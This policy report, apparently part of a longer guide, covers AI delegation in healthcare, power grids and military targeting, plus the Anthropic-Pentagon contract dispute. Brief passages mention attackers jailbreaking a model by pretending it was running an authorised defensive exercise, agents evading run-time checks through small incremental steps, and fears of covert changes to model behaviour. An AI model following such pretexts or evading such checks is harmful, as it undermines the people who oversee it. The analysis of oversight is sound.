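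The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets conditions including monthly reports, a notice telling patients that they are dealing with AI, and a way for them to complain to the state. Either party can end the agreement at any time. It runs for 12 months, so it expires in early January 2027 unless the parties extend it.

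Results from the first five months look like this for every 100 requests:

| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctors concluded |
|---|---|
| Recommended renewal: 72 | About 66 appropriate; the doctor wanted more information on the other 6 or so |
| Passed the case to a doctor: 28 | About 19 rightly passed on; about 9 overcautious |

A second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first wanted more information, and at least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals. That figure is biased in the system's favour because only disputed cases went to a second doctor, so a second opinion could overturn an objection but not an approval. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known about it. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence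 Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records, which would address part of this problem. The state has also begun an independent review.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The absence of serious incidents is reassuring about phase one, but it is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a doctor had to approve every renewal.

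It is also unclear how many cases justify less review. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the figure as the first 250 patients. Even with no errors in 250 cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.2 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is little assurance against a rare but fatal drug interaction.

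The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking for immediate suspension. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision, though it later dropped two drugs from the list. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford was also concerned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if an error injures a patient, and that vendors may be able to change a system substantially after adoption with less scrutiny than it first received. The agreement preserves patients' right to seek legal remedies, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the AI, but neither settles who would be at fault.

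Utah cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. But under the agency's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device. The pilot therefore seems to depend on the FDA continuing not to intervene, and a new commissioner could change that.

Utah has since added three more agreements, announced on 5 October and described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), covering refills, acne treatment and pelvic-floor physiotherapy. In the acne pilot, Nolla Health's software scans a patient's face, chooses one of eight creams or gels and writes a first prescription. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then spot-checks at least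 10 per cent each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

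### Decisions that states reserve for clinicians

Several other states have gone the opposite way, mostly in their rules for insurers. US insurers often decide before treatment whether it is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or other qualified professional to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers there can still use AI to sort or approve requests. Texas prohibits the use of automated systems to make such refusals, even in part, and Arizona has required a medical director to review each refusal personally since July 2026.

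A 2025 Illinois law bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions on its own, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan that AI drafts.

The insurance laws sensibly focus on refusals, since a wrongful refusal can leave a patient untreated. But they work only if the doctor has time to read the file, just as a commander needs time to review a long target list before approving it. They also do not apply when a hospital makes a patient wait because its planning system has given the bed to someone else.

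### Europe and Britain

The European Union has no general exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes. It is class IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Closed-loop treatment systems are class III. From class IIa upwards, an independent "notified body" must normally assess the product before sale.

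AI in a device that a notified body must assess is also high-risk under the AI Act, so the device's maker must meet the Act's duties on matters such as data, record-keeping and human oversight. The Omnibus postponed these duties to August 2028 for regulated products. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the category that already covers trains and aircraft, where most of these duties do not apply directly. A hospital signing a long contract should check what became of that proposal.

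Great Britain still uses regulations from 2002, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's. Under the 2002 regulations, much advisory software is in the lowest class, and its maker can certify it without outside assessment. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency plans to put more software into higher classes. It also runs the AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and regulators test difficult AI devices together. In 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

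In England, hospitals also have duties that do not depend on whether software counts as a medical device. NHS safety standards require an organisation introducing a health IT system to appoint a clinician responsible for its safety, record possible hazards and explain in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable. A system for allocating beds can come under these standards even if no device regulator reviews it.

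### The bed planner

Suppose one bed is free and two patients need it. Mrs Khan is frail and will probably stay four days, while Mr Lee will probably stay one. She waits one day if he goes first, and he waits four days if she does. A planner told to minimise total waiting therefore chooses Mr Lee. If another one-day patient arrives every morning, it will keep choosing the new arrival, and Mrs Khan may wait all week.

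The planner has decided who gets treated first without analysing a symptom or recommending a treatment. In the United States it is probably not a device, since the 2016 law also excludes administrative software for tasks such as admissions and appointment schedules. That changes if the planner starts making clinical judgments. FDA treats software as a device if it uses a stroke patient's scan report and other medical information to decide whether to transfer the patient to a specialist centre, or if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to detect deterioration. But if a nurse types "urgent" or "routine" and the planner uses that label, it can produce the same list of patients without any device rule applying.

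EU law covers more of these systems. The AI Act lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk whether or not they are medical devices. A planner that ranks patients in an emergency department may well count as high-risk, but one that schedules next month's operations probably does not.

The case for regulation is that administrative choices can harm patients in ways that staff do not notice. In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani and colleagues (2022) studied scheduling software that predicts which patients will miss appointments and puts them in double-booked slots. At the clinic they examined, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of not attending, so the method made them wait longer. No individual booking would have looked wrong, and a patient such as Mrs Khan cannot complain about a formula she does not know exists.

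Opponents can reply that bed managers have always made these choices, by telephone and whiteboard, without FDA approval. A planner at least applies a rule that people can examine. Patients would wait in corridors while a planner went through approval before sale, and approval would prove little because a bed planner's effect depends on each hospital's wards and staffing. Other laws also apply. US emergency departments must examine anyone who comes in and stabilise emergencies, however a planner ranks them. A 2024 federal rule requires hospitals to look for discrimination in tools that support clinical decisions, although a hospital might argue that allocating beds is administration.

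The objection to approval before sale seems right, but it does not justify having no rules. Duties like England's would fit better, because under them the hospital that chooses the objective would have to identify the hazard and name someone responsible for it. For the planner above, that person could set a maximum wait, let a nurse override the list, and check each month whether older or disabled patients are waiting longer than others.

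## Deciding which decisions to delegate

The rules leave many choices about delegation open. A hospital may let software assign patients to beds or only suggest assignments, and a headquarters may rely on an agent's target list or have its own analysts search as well. Delegation means authorizing a system to make a specified kind of decision within specified limits, so someone first has to list the decisions.

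### A procedure for delegating

The list should include decisions that nobody normally writes down. "Propose a target" sounds like one decision, but it includes choosing which sensor feeds to search, whether two readings come from the same vehicle, how much evidence is enough, and what to leave out of the report. An organisation can then ask five questions about each decision:

- How much harm would a wrong decision do?
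- Can anyone undo it?
- How much time is there before it must take effect?
- Can a person check it in that time, with the information available?
- Who answers for it?

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use similar criteria in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper. They would put tighter limits on an agent that sends emails than on one that drafts them, because sending cannot be undone. They also treat delegation as including the transfer of responsibility as well as the division of a task.

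Anyone held responsible for a decision should have been able to reject it. Otherwise, commanders may feel that a confidence score authorised a killing they ordered. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by the US defence institute DKI APCSS, calls this use of a machine's output "moral insulation".

A rough calculation can show whether human approval does more good than harm. Let *p* be the probability that the system's decision is wrong, *H* the harm from a wrong decision, *c* the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches, and *D* the harm from waiting for the review. Approval reduces expected harm if *cpH* > *D*. Suppose one dose change in 200 is wrong, and each wrong change does 1,000 units of harm on some agreed scale. If a pharmacist catches 60 per cent of the errors, review prevents 0.6 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 3 units of harm per decision on average, so it is clearly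 worthwhile if the delay causes only 0.5 units.

If the pharmacist has ten seconds per case and catches only 5 per cent, the review prevents 0.25 units of expected harm, too little to justify the review. But dropping it would leave the full 5 units. The hospital would do better to give the pharmacist more time, restrict the system to smaller changes, or leave the decision with clinicians. The formula also leaves out who is accountable for the decision, and the law may require a person's judgment whatever the result.

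These considerations suggest some default rules:

- If a wrong decision would do serious harm that nobody can undo, a person approves it and has time to check it.
- If the harm is small or easy to reverse, the system may act, and people check samples afterwards.
- If the decision is too fast for anyone, people set the trigger and the limits beforehand, and a simple, well-tested device carries it out.
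- If nobody can check the decision or nobody answers for it, the organisation does not delegate it.

The table applies the procedure to seven decisions. The ratings are the author's illustration, and a hospital, utility or headquarters should replace them with its own.

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can it be undone? | Time available | Can a person check it? | Who answers | What to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
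| Allocating beds | Usually moderate, sometimes grave | Mostly, but not the days spent waiting | Minutes to hours | Each booking, yes; unfair patterns, only over months | Bed manager and a named clinician | Routine allocation, with a maximum wait and a nurse's override |
| Changing a drug dose | Can be fatal | Not once the drug has acted | Minutes for insulin, days for many drugs | Yes, if the record is complete | Prescriber | Small changes within a range that a clinician has set |
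| Switching a power line | Can kill a repair crew | The switch, yes; an injury, no | Hours, for planned work | Yes, against the network diagram | Control engineer | Proposals only; the engineer approves each step |
| Shedding load | Grave for people who depend on electrical equipment | Supply, yes; harm to patients, perhaps not | Seconds in an emergency, hours in a planned shortage | Beforehand, yes; during an emergency, no | Network operator | Emergency disconnection, from a list and trigger that people have set |
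| Scheduling military supply | Usually moderate; grave if a unit runs out | Often, until the convoy leaves | Hours to days | Mostly | Logistics officer | Routine schedules that keep every unit above a set reserve |
| Proposing a target | Civilian deaths, if the commander adopts it | Yes, until the strike; omissions are hard to notice | Usually hours to days | Only with access to the original evidence | Intelligence officer and commander | Searching and suggesting, with the evidence attached |
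| Approving a strike | Deaths | No | Seconds to days | Depends on time and evidence | Commander | Nothing, except narrow defence against incoming missiles |

Shedding load means cutting off some customers so that the rest of the network survives. After a large power station fails, the grid's frequency drops. If it falls by 0.5 hertz a second, it takes 2.4 seconds to go from 50 hertz to 48.8, the level at which automatic disconnection begins in Britain. Engineers can't choose which districts to cut in that time, but they can spend months beforehand deciding that the district with the hospital is cut last. In a planned shortage they have hours, so they can choose at the time.

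The row on supply covers very different risks. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas. The other removes the unit screening the main force, an hour before that force is committed. A rule that lets the agent "reassign units" would allow both. An organisation should therefore rate decisions by what they could affect rather than by the name of the action.

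Target proposals may be less safe in practice than they look in the table. A commander can reject any name on a list but cannot consider a report that the agent never showed. The most thorough argument against using such agents at all starts from this problem.

### Davidovic's argument

Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, argues that human judgment fails in some parts of targeting when agents built on language models do the work there. Jovana Davidovic is a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, and her preprint of 7 April had not been through peer review. The argument has four steps:

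1. Such agents are useful to armed forces because they take initiative and interpret.
2. An agent that does so makes judgments that people would otherwise make.
3. Human judgment is therefore ineffectual in the parts of targeting where these agents work.
4. Justified targeting requires effective human judgment, so some uses of these agents cannot be justified.

Her conclusion covers data fusion, which combines reports and sensor readings into one picture, and battle management in lethal operations. She accepts that other military agents may be compatible with human control.

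For step 1, Davidovic imagines a commander who believes that one of several trucks holds a hostage and asks an agent to find out which. Older software could search only for what its programmers had anticipated, whereas an agent might notice that three cameras had recorded a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a language-model agent at the centre of Anduril's Lattice, her main example of a battle-management platform. But the Defense Innovation Unit has offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language, and the Pentagon launched Agent Network two months after her paper. Armed forces clearly want these abilities, but her examples are hypothetical, so it is less certain that agents fuse data better than well-built conventional software.

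Step 2 is easiest to see in small choices. If radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures one at 38, the agent decides whether there are one or two vehicles. It may also decide that its evidence is good enough when a more cautious system would have asked a person. Programmers can write a rule about when to ask, but Davidovic points out that the language model may end up interpreting the rule. Because of its memory, the agent may also respond differently to two situations that look identical to an officer, and the officer cannot tell whether it remembered something useful or made a mistake.

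For step 3, Davidovic sets a modest minimum, which is that somebody's judgment should be among the main reasons one target was struck and not another. She compares the commander to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that the suspect was nearby and owned the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's omission explains why the suspect was charged.

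The comparison illustrates the danger well but doesn't fully support her argument. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and a commander's staff can likewise open the original reports, look for signs that a target is civilian, and sample what the agent discarded. If they read 300 discarded reports chosen at random and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the discarded reports are relevant. Among 100,000 discarded reports, that could still leave nearly a thousand relevant ones, and one of them might concern tonight's target. Staff therefore also need to search separately for reports on each target.

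Davidovic replies that there is too much data for humans to oversee in real time, and that any overseer would need another AI system to interpret it. This is a convincing argument against having people review everything an agent does in a day, but a less convincing one against having them review the fifty targets it finally proposes, if the staff have time to investigate them.

Step 4 depends on where the requirement for human judgment applies. Davidovic quotes the December 2025 draft text from international talks on autonomous weapons, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over those weapons but does not clearly extend to software that sorts intelligence for a human commander. She can answer that the requirement's purposes, such as safety and being able to hold someone responsible, matter just as much at that earlier stage. That seems right, but it supports a narrower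 conclusion than hers. A headquarters should not use an agent to propose targets unless its staff can trace each proposal to the evidence and search for what the agent left out.

She considers two responses for international governance. One is to ban agents built on language models from data fusion and battle management. She rejects this as unrealistic because such agents are already in use and armed forces are investing in them, though she leaves open whether a ban would be right in an ideal world. The other is to rethink the role of human judgment, which she breaks into four measures:

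- stop relying on human judgment as the main safeguard in places where it cannot work;
- develop new ways of testing, including tests of people and agents working together;
- require oversight mechanisms, including control software that no language model interprets;
- set limits on how far removed a person's judgment may be from the outcome.

These measures are sensible, but they would govern uses that she concludes are unjustified. A single headquarters can act on that conclusion without waiting for a worldwide ban, by declining to use an agent for target lists while its government negotiates.

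### Building the commander's intent into the system

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, writing in a personal capacity, agree with Davidovic that final approval comes too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they warn that algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets before anyone is asked to approve the strike. They object to step 2, not to the claim that agents are useful. Under their proposal, Synthesized Command and Control (SYNTHComm), people build the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights. They argue that the software's later choices then still carry out human judgment, so it does not need to stop and ask.

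They describe the agent's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), where *f* is how often something changes. Low frequencies stand for lasting matters such as policy and intent, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part to give the system's actual behaviour, *S*(*f*). On the simplest reading, *S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*)*A*(*f*). If *W* is 1 for lasting objectives and 0.2 for quick reactions, the system keeps its objectives and reacts at a fifth of its normal strength.

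It is unclear what a fifth of a decision to fire would be. How quickly behaviour changes is also a poor guide to harm, because switching sensors and shooting at a truck can both be quick reactions. Annett and Giordano give no worked example and report no experiment. They also use *S*(*f*) for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the caption to their diagram. For now, SYNTHComm is closer to an analogy than to a design an engineer could build.

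It also makes the strong assumption that a commander can express intent completely enough to cover situations nobody has foreseen. A human subordinate who receives a vague order can draw on shared training or ask what the commander meant. According to Richard and colleagues, an agent may reorder priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander, and an outside observer cannot tell which.

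*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) also proposes moving away from direct control, partly on the ground that it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit them to meet control requirements. There is not much of a paradox here, since a limited system can still be useful, like an insulin pump with a maximum dose.

### Adjusting autonomy to the mission

Annett and Giordano's earlier versions of the model gave people more to do while the system was running. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they allowed the system more latitude in sorting intelligence but required immediate human approval for designating and engaging targets. They accepted that this would slow decisions and thought better judgment was worth the delay.

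*Losing the Loop*, published in April 2026, sets out five levels of autonomy. At level 1, the software gathers data and makes recommendations, and a person decides. At level 3, it carries out limited tasks while people supervise. At level 5, it directs its own actions in complex environments, and people influence it through the limits and tests they imposed beforehand. Commanders would adjust the level to the mission and the risk, and human checkpoints would be compulsory when a situation escalates past a defined threshold.

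The May article argues against halting for human input at a crucial point, so a buyer offered SYNTHComm should ask whether it includes the April checkpoints. The two approaches are compatible if the system stops only at a few thresholds and otherwise follows its built-in limits.

Adjustable autonomy works as a reply to step 3 only if people can define the risky situations in advance and something reliable can recognise them. If the agent judges when a situation has escalated, it also decides when to call a person, which is the kind of initiative that worries Davidovic. The levels can also conflict, because Annett and Giordano want deeper human involvement when risk is high but allow more autonomy when time is short, and a target that will soon drive away from a crowded market is both risky and urgent. A workable policy would have to rank risk and urgency, and for a strike, risk should come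 first.

The levels also class some of the work that Davidovic considers most dangerous as low autonomy. An agent that only sorts intelligence and recommends targets would sit at level 1 or 2. Annett and Giordano partly accept this problem, noting that at level 2 the system's framing starts to shape what people perceive before they deliberate. Setting the level therefore does little for step 3 unless staff can also examine the evidence behind the recommendation.

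### Enforcing authority while the system runs

Burak Oktenli, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, proposes a mechanism that checks an AI agent's authority before each action. He places it outside the AI system because an attacker can get a model to ignore its own limits. In an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, attackers got a model to do most of the work of attacking about thirty organisations by telling it that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise.

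The agent's authority would depend on what its action would affect. It could reposition a sensor by itself, but a strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The mechanism would hold a high-stakes action for a limited time and abort it if authorisation did not arrive.

This requires much less work from people in advance than SYNTHComm does. They have to list kinds of action and the places or people each may affect, but they don't have to translate intent into mathematics. Richard and colleagues describe several tools that enforce such limits when a model's output becomes a command to other software. In one approach, developers verify a policy before use, and a checker then compares each proposed action with it. Other approaches guarantee compliance only with a stated probability. If an agent obeys a limit in 99.9 per cent of runs, and the runs are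 independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs is about 63 per cent. Buyers of a system that will be used for strikes should therefore want a check that blocks violations.

The mechanism still depends on correct identification of the target. If a data-fusion agent has labelled a school bus as a troop carrier, the mechanism applies the rule for troop carriers, and an officer who sees the same label may approve the strike. Run-time limits are therefore a good answer to the fear that an agent will act without authority, but they do little to rebut step 3.

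Oktenli also observes that harmless steps can add up to serious harm, and his proposed limits do not fully deal with this. An agent could move the screening unit away a kilometre at a time, and each move would pass the check. A rule about the result, such as "the main force must always have a screen", would catch this, but only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

Aborting when no authorisation arrives is the right default for a strike, since the commander can usually order it later, but the wrong one for emergency load shedding, where doing nothing may black out the whole network. So the people who write the limits have to choose the default separately for each decision.

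### The argument from speed

Advocates of more autonomy often say that people are too slow, and for some decisions this is physically true. No engineer could disconnect a damaged power line as quickly as protection equipment does. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 83 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 28. The crew can switch on the ship's defences and set what the defences may shoot at, but may not have time to approve each interception. These cases support fast, narrow automation, but not necessarily a language-model agent, which may also be too slow.

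Other decisions are slow enough for a person to approve individually, but there are too many to approve them all. An insulin controller that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a patient who had to approve every one could not sleep.

An opponent may also force quick decisions. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives the example of an attacker whose AI finds and exploits a software flaw in minutes while the defender's repair waits for a person to review it. The intrusion Oktenli describes is reasonable evidence for this, as human attackers intervened at only a few points. But many defensive measures are easy to reverse. If an agent wrongly disconnects an office computer, someone can reconnect it. Strikes that a headquarters plans days ahead do not require the same speed.

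Suppliers and buyers can also make people look slow. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026), by Dan Tadross and Jared Jonker of Scale AI, argues that commanders must move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" because reviewing every data packet by hand creates "a fatal bottleneck". Hardly anyone proposes that commanders do this. The post compares agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's, but reports no test in which removing human approval improved the result.

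Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has put similar pressure on the Pentagon's own programmes. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He gave officials 30 days to define measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, with reports at least monthly after that, and described barriers in testing as operational risks. This pressure concerns how fast the department adopts software, and a planner that enters service a month later can still answer just as quickly.

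There is better evidence that AI speeds up staff work. The Pentagon's AI chief told a House committee that greater use of AI had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command during the Iran war (Stanley, 2026). CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI as cutting decision timelines from days to minutes, but stresses that people must still verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. Neither source shows that human approval caused the delay, or that faster strikes were better.

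Suppose analysis takes 48 hours and the commander's review takes 30 minutes. If agents cut the analysis to 30 minutes, the total falls by about 98 per cent, from 48.5 hours to one hour. The review now takes half of that hour and looks like an obstacle, although it is no slower than before. Removing it would save only another 1 per cent of the original time.

The April targeting doctrine suggests that US forces may need completely autonomous systems, partly because of speed. Oktenli thinks that slowing systems to human speed would give an adversary the advantage, but would still make a strike near civilian infrastructure wait for a person's decision. States that promise to keep human control of nuclear weapons accept the same delay, even when they may have only minutes to decide.

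A buyer who hears that a decision must be made too quickly for people can ask what event sets the deadline and what would be lost by acting five minutes later. The buyer can also ask whether the system could take a reversible step, such as isolating a computer, moving a ship or keeping a camera on a truck, while someone checks the rest of the plan.

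## Setting limits in supplier contracts

An organisation that has decided what its planner may do still depends on the planner's supplier. The supplier of a general-purpose planner seldom knows what the customer will use it for, and the customer cannot inspect a language model well enough to predict its behaviour. Statutes leave much of this unregulated, especially for military planning, but the supplier and customer can agree in their contract on limits that no legislature has considered.

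| Term | What the buyer needs | What the supplier wants |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Freedom to use the planner for every task it bought it for | To keep the product out of work that it does badly or that the company opposes |
| Changes to the model | The version it tested, until it has tested another | Freedom to replace or retire old versions |
| Access for testing | Enough access to try the planner on its own cases | Protection for trade secrets |
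| Logs | Complete records under its own control | Some way to detect misuse |
| Notice of incidents | Early warning of faults found at other customers | Control over publicity and liability |
| Right to suspend service | A service that continues while people depend on it | A way to stop misuse or a dangerous fault |

A gap in one contract term can undermine another. If a supplier prohibits a use but doesn't see the logs, it will probably never learn that the customer has ignored the ban. Anthropic was in this position with the Pentagon.

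### The two uses Anthropic excluded

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

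In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

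In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Department spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The immediate disagreement was therefore more about whether a supplier could set such limits than about what the Pentagon planned to do.

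Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If his account is right, the Pentagon's objection to that procedure was reasonable. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

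Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats conflicted, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. During the negotiations he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

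At 3.47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei more contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

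### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March with an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* that the government's lawyers had by then retreated from Hegseth's announcement and accepted that military contractors could still use Claude for other work. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had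 unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under FASCSA, refused to suspend that designation on 8 April (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, *Order*, 2026) and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found that Anthropic manipulates the product by training Claude to refuse some tasks. Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should cover only subversive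 or deceptive acts, as the words around it do, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

The courts reached opposite results on the designations because the statutes are worded differently, but they also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court concluded that the contract dispute was the reason for the Pentagon's action, and noted that the Pentagon had never retaliated during the company's years of public advocacy.

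Michael had also warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. In California, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government then relied more on the fear that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it. This is possible in principle, and the appeals court's majority thought a similar fear reasonable. But the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new version before approving it, so they would probably notice crude refusals but might miss subtle ones.

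Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was apparently still pending in early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

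The ruling also affects suppliers that set no ethical restrictions. According to National Law Review, the government could now designate a company because it can cut off a customer for non-payment or send out software updates. Such designations may be rare, because the Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But companies that sell to the Pentagon now have a reason to narrowly define their powers to update software and suspend service.

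### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and published several of the clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes other contract papers, released through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The news site, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, received more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. In September it was still waiting for Google's agreement on classified networks, so the comparison below uses Google's earlier prototype contract.

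| Term | OpenAI, classified networks (2026) | Google, prototype papers (from July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and established safety protocols | Prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No clause reported |
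| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | No clause reported |
| Control of safeguards | OpenAI runs and updates them, and the model stays in the cloud | No clause reported |
| Oversight | A section on "System Oversight", entirely redacted; OpenAI also supplies security-cleared staff | No such section; Google briefs officials, forecasts risks and runs seminars on responsible AI |
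| Ending the contract | OpenAI says it could terminate if the government breaks the terms | No clause reported |

The gaps in the Google column do not prove that Google accepted unlimited use, because its later agreement may contain limits.

OpenAI has publicly promised that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but its weapons clause applies only where existing rules require human control. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review, so the clause might not cover an approved weapon. OpenAI also relies on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the weapon itself. This rules out a drone that carries the model, but a model in a data centre could still assign targets to drones while the radio link held. The clause also doesn't mention planners that only propose targets.

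The surveillance clause improved within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but still allowed the Pentagon to use personal data bought from brokers (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The version of 2 March covers purchased data but still applies only to "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. It would not clearly cover an agent that gathered information on Americans while looking for something else, which was one of Amodei's concerns.

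According to OpenAI, later changes in the law cannot loosen these limits because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing. But in the published text, only Directive 3000.09 has a date, in a sentence about testing, and the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has none. The missing date could matter soon, since Trump has ordered an update of the directive. A buyer or supplier who wants the current version of a rule to keep applying should attach its dated text to the contract.

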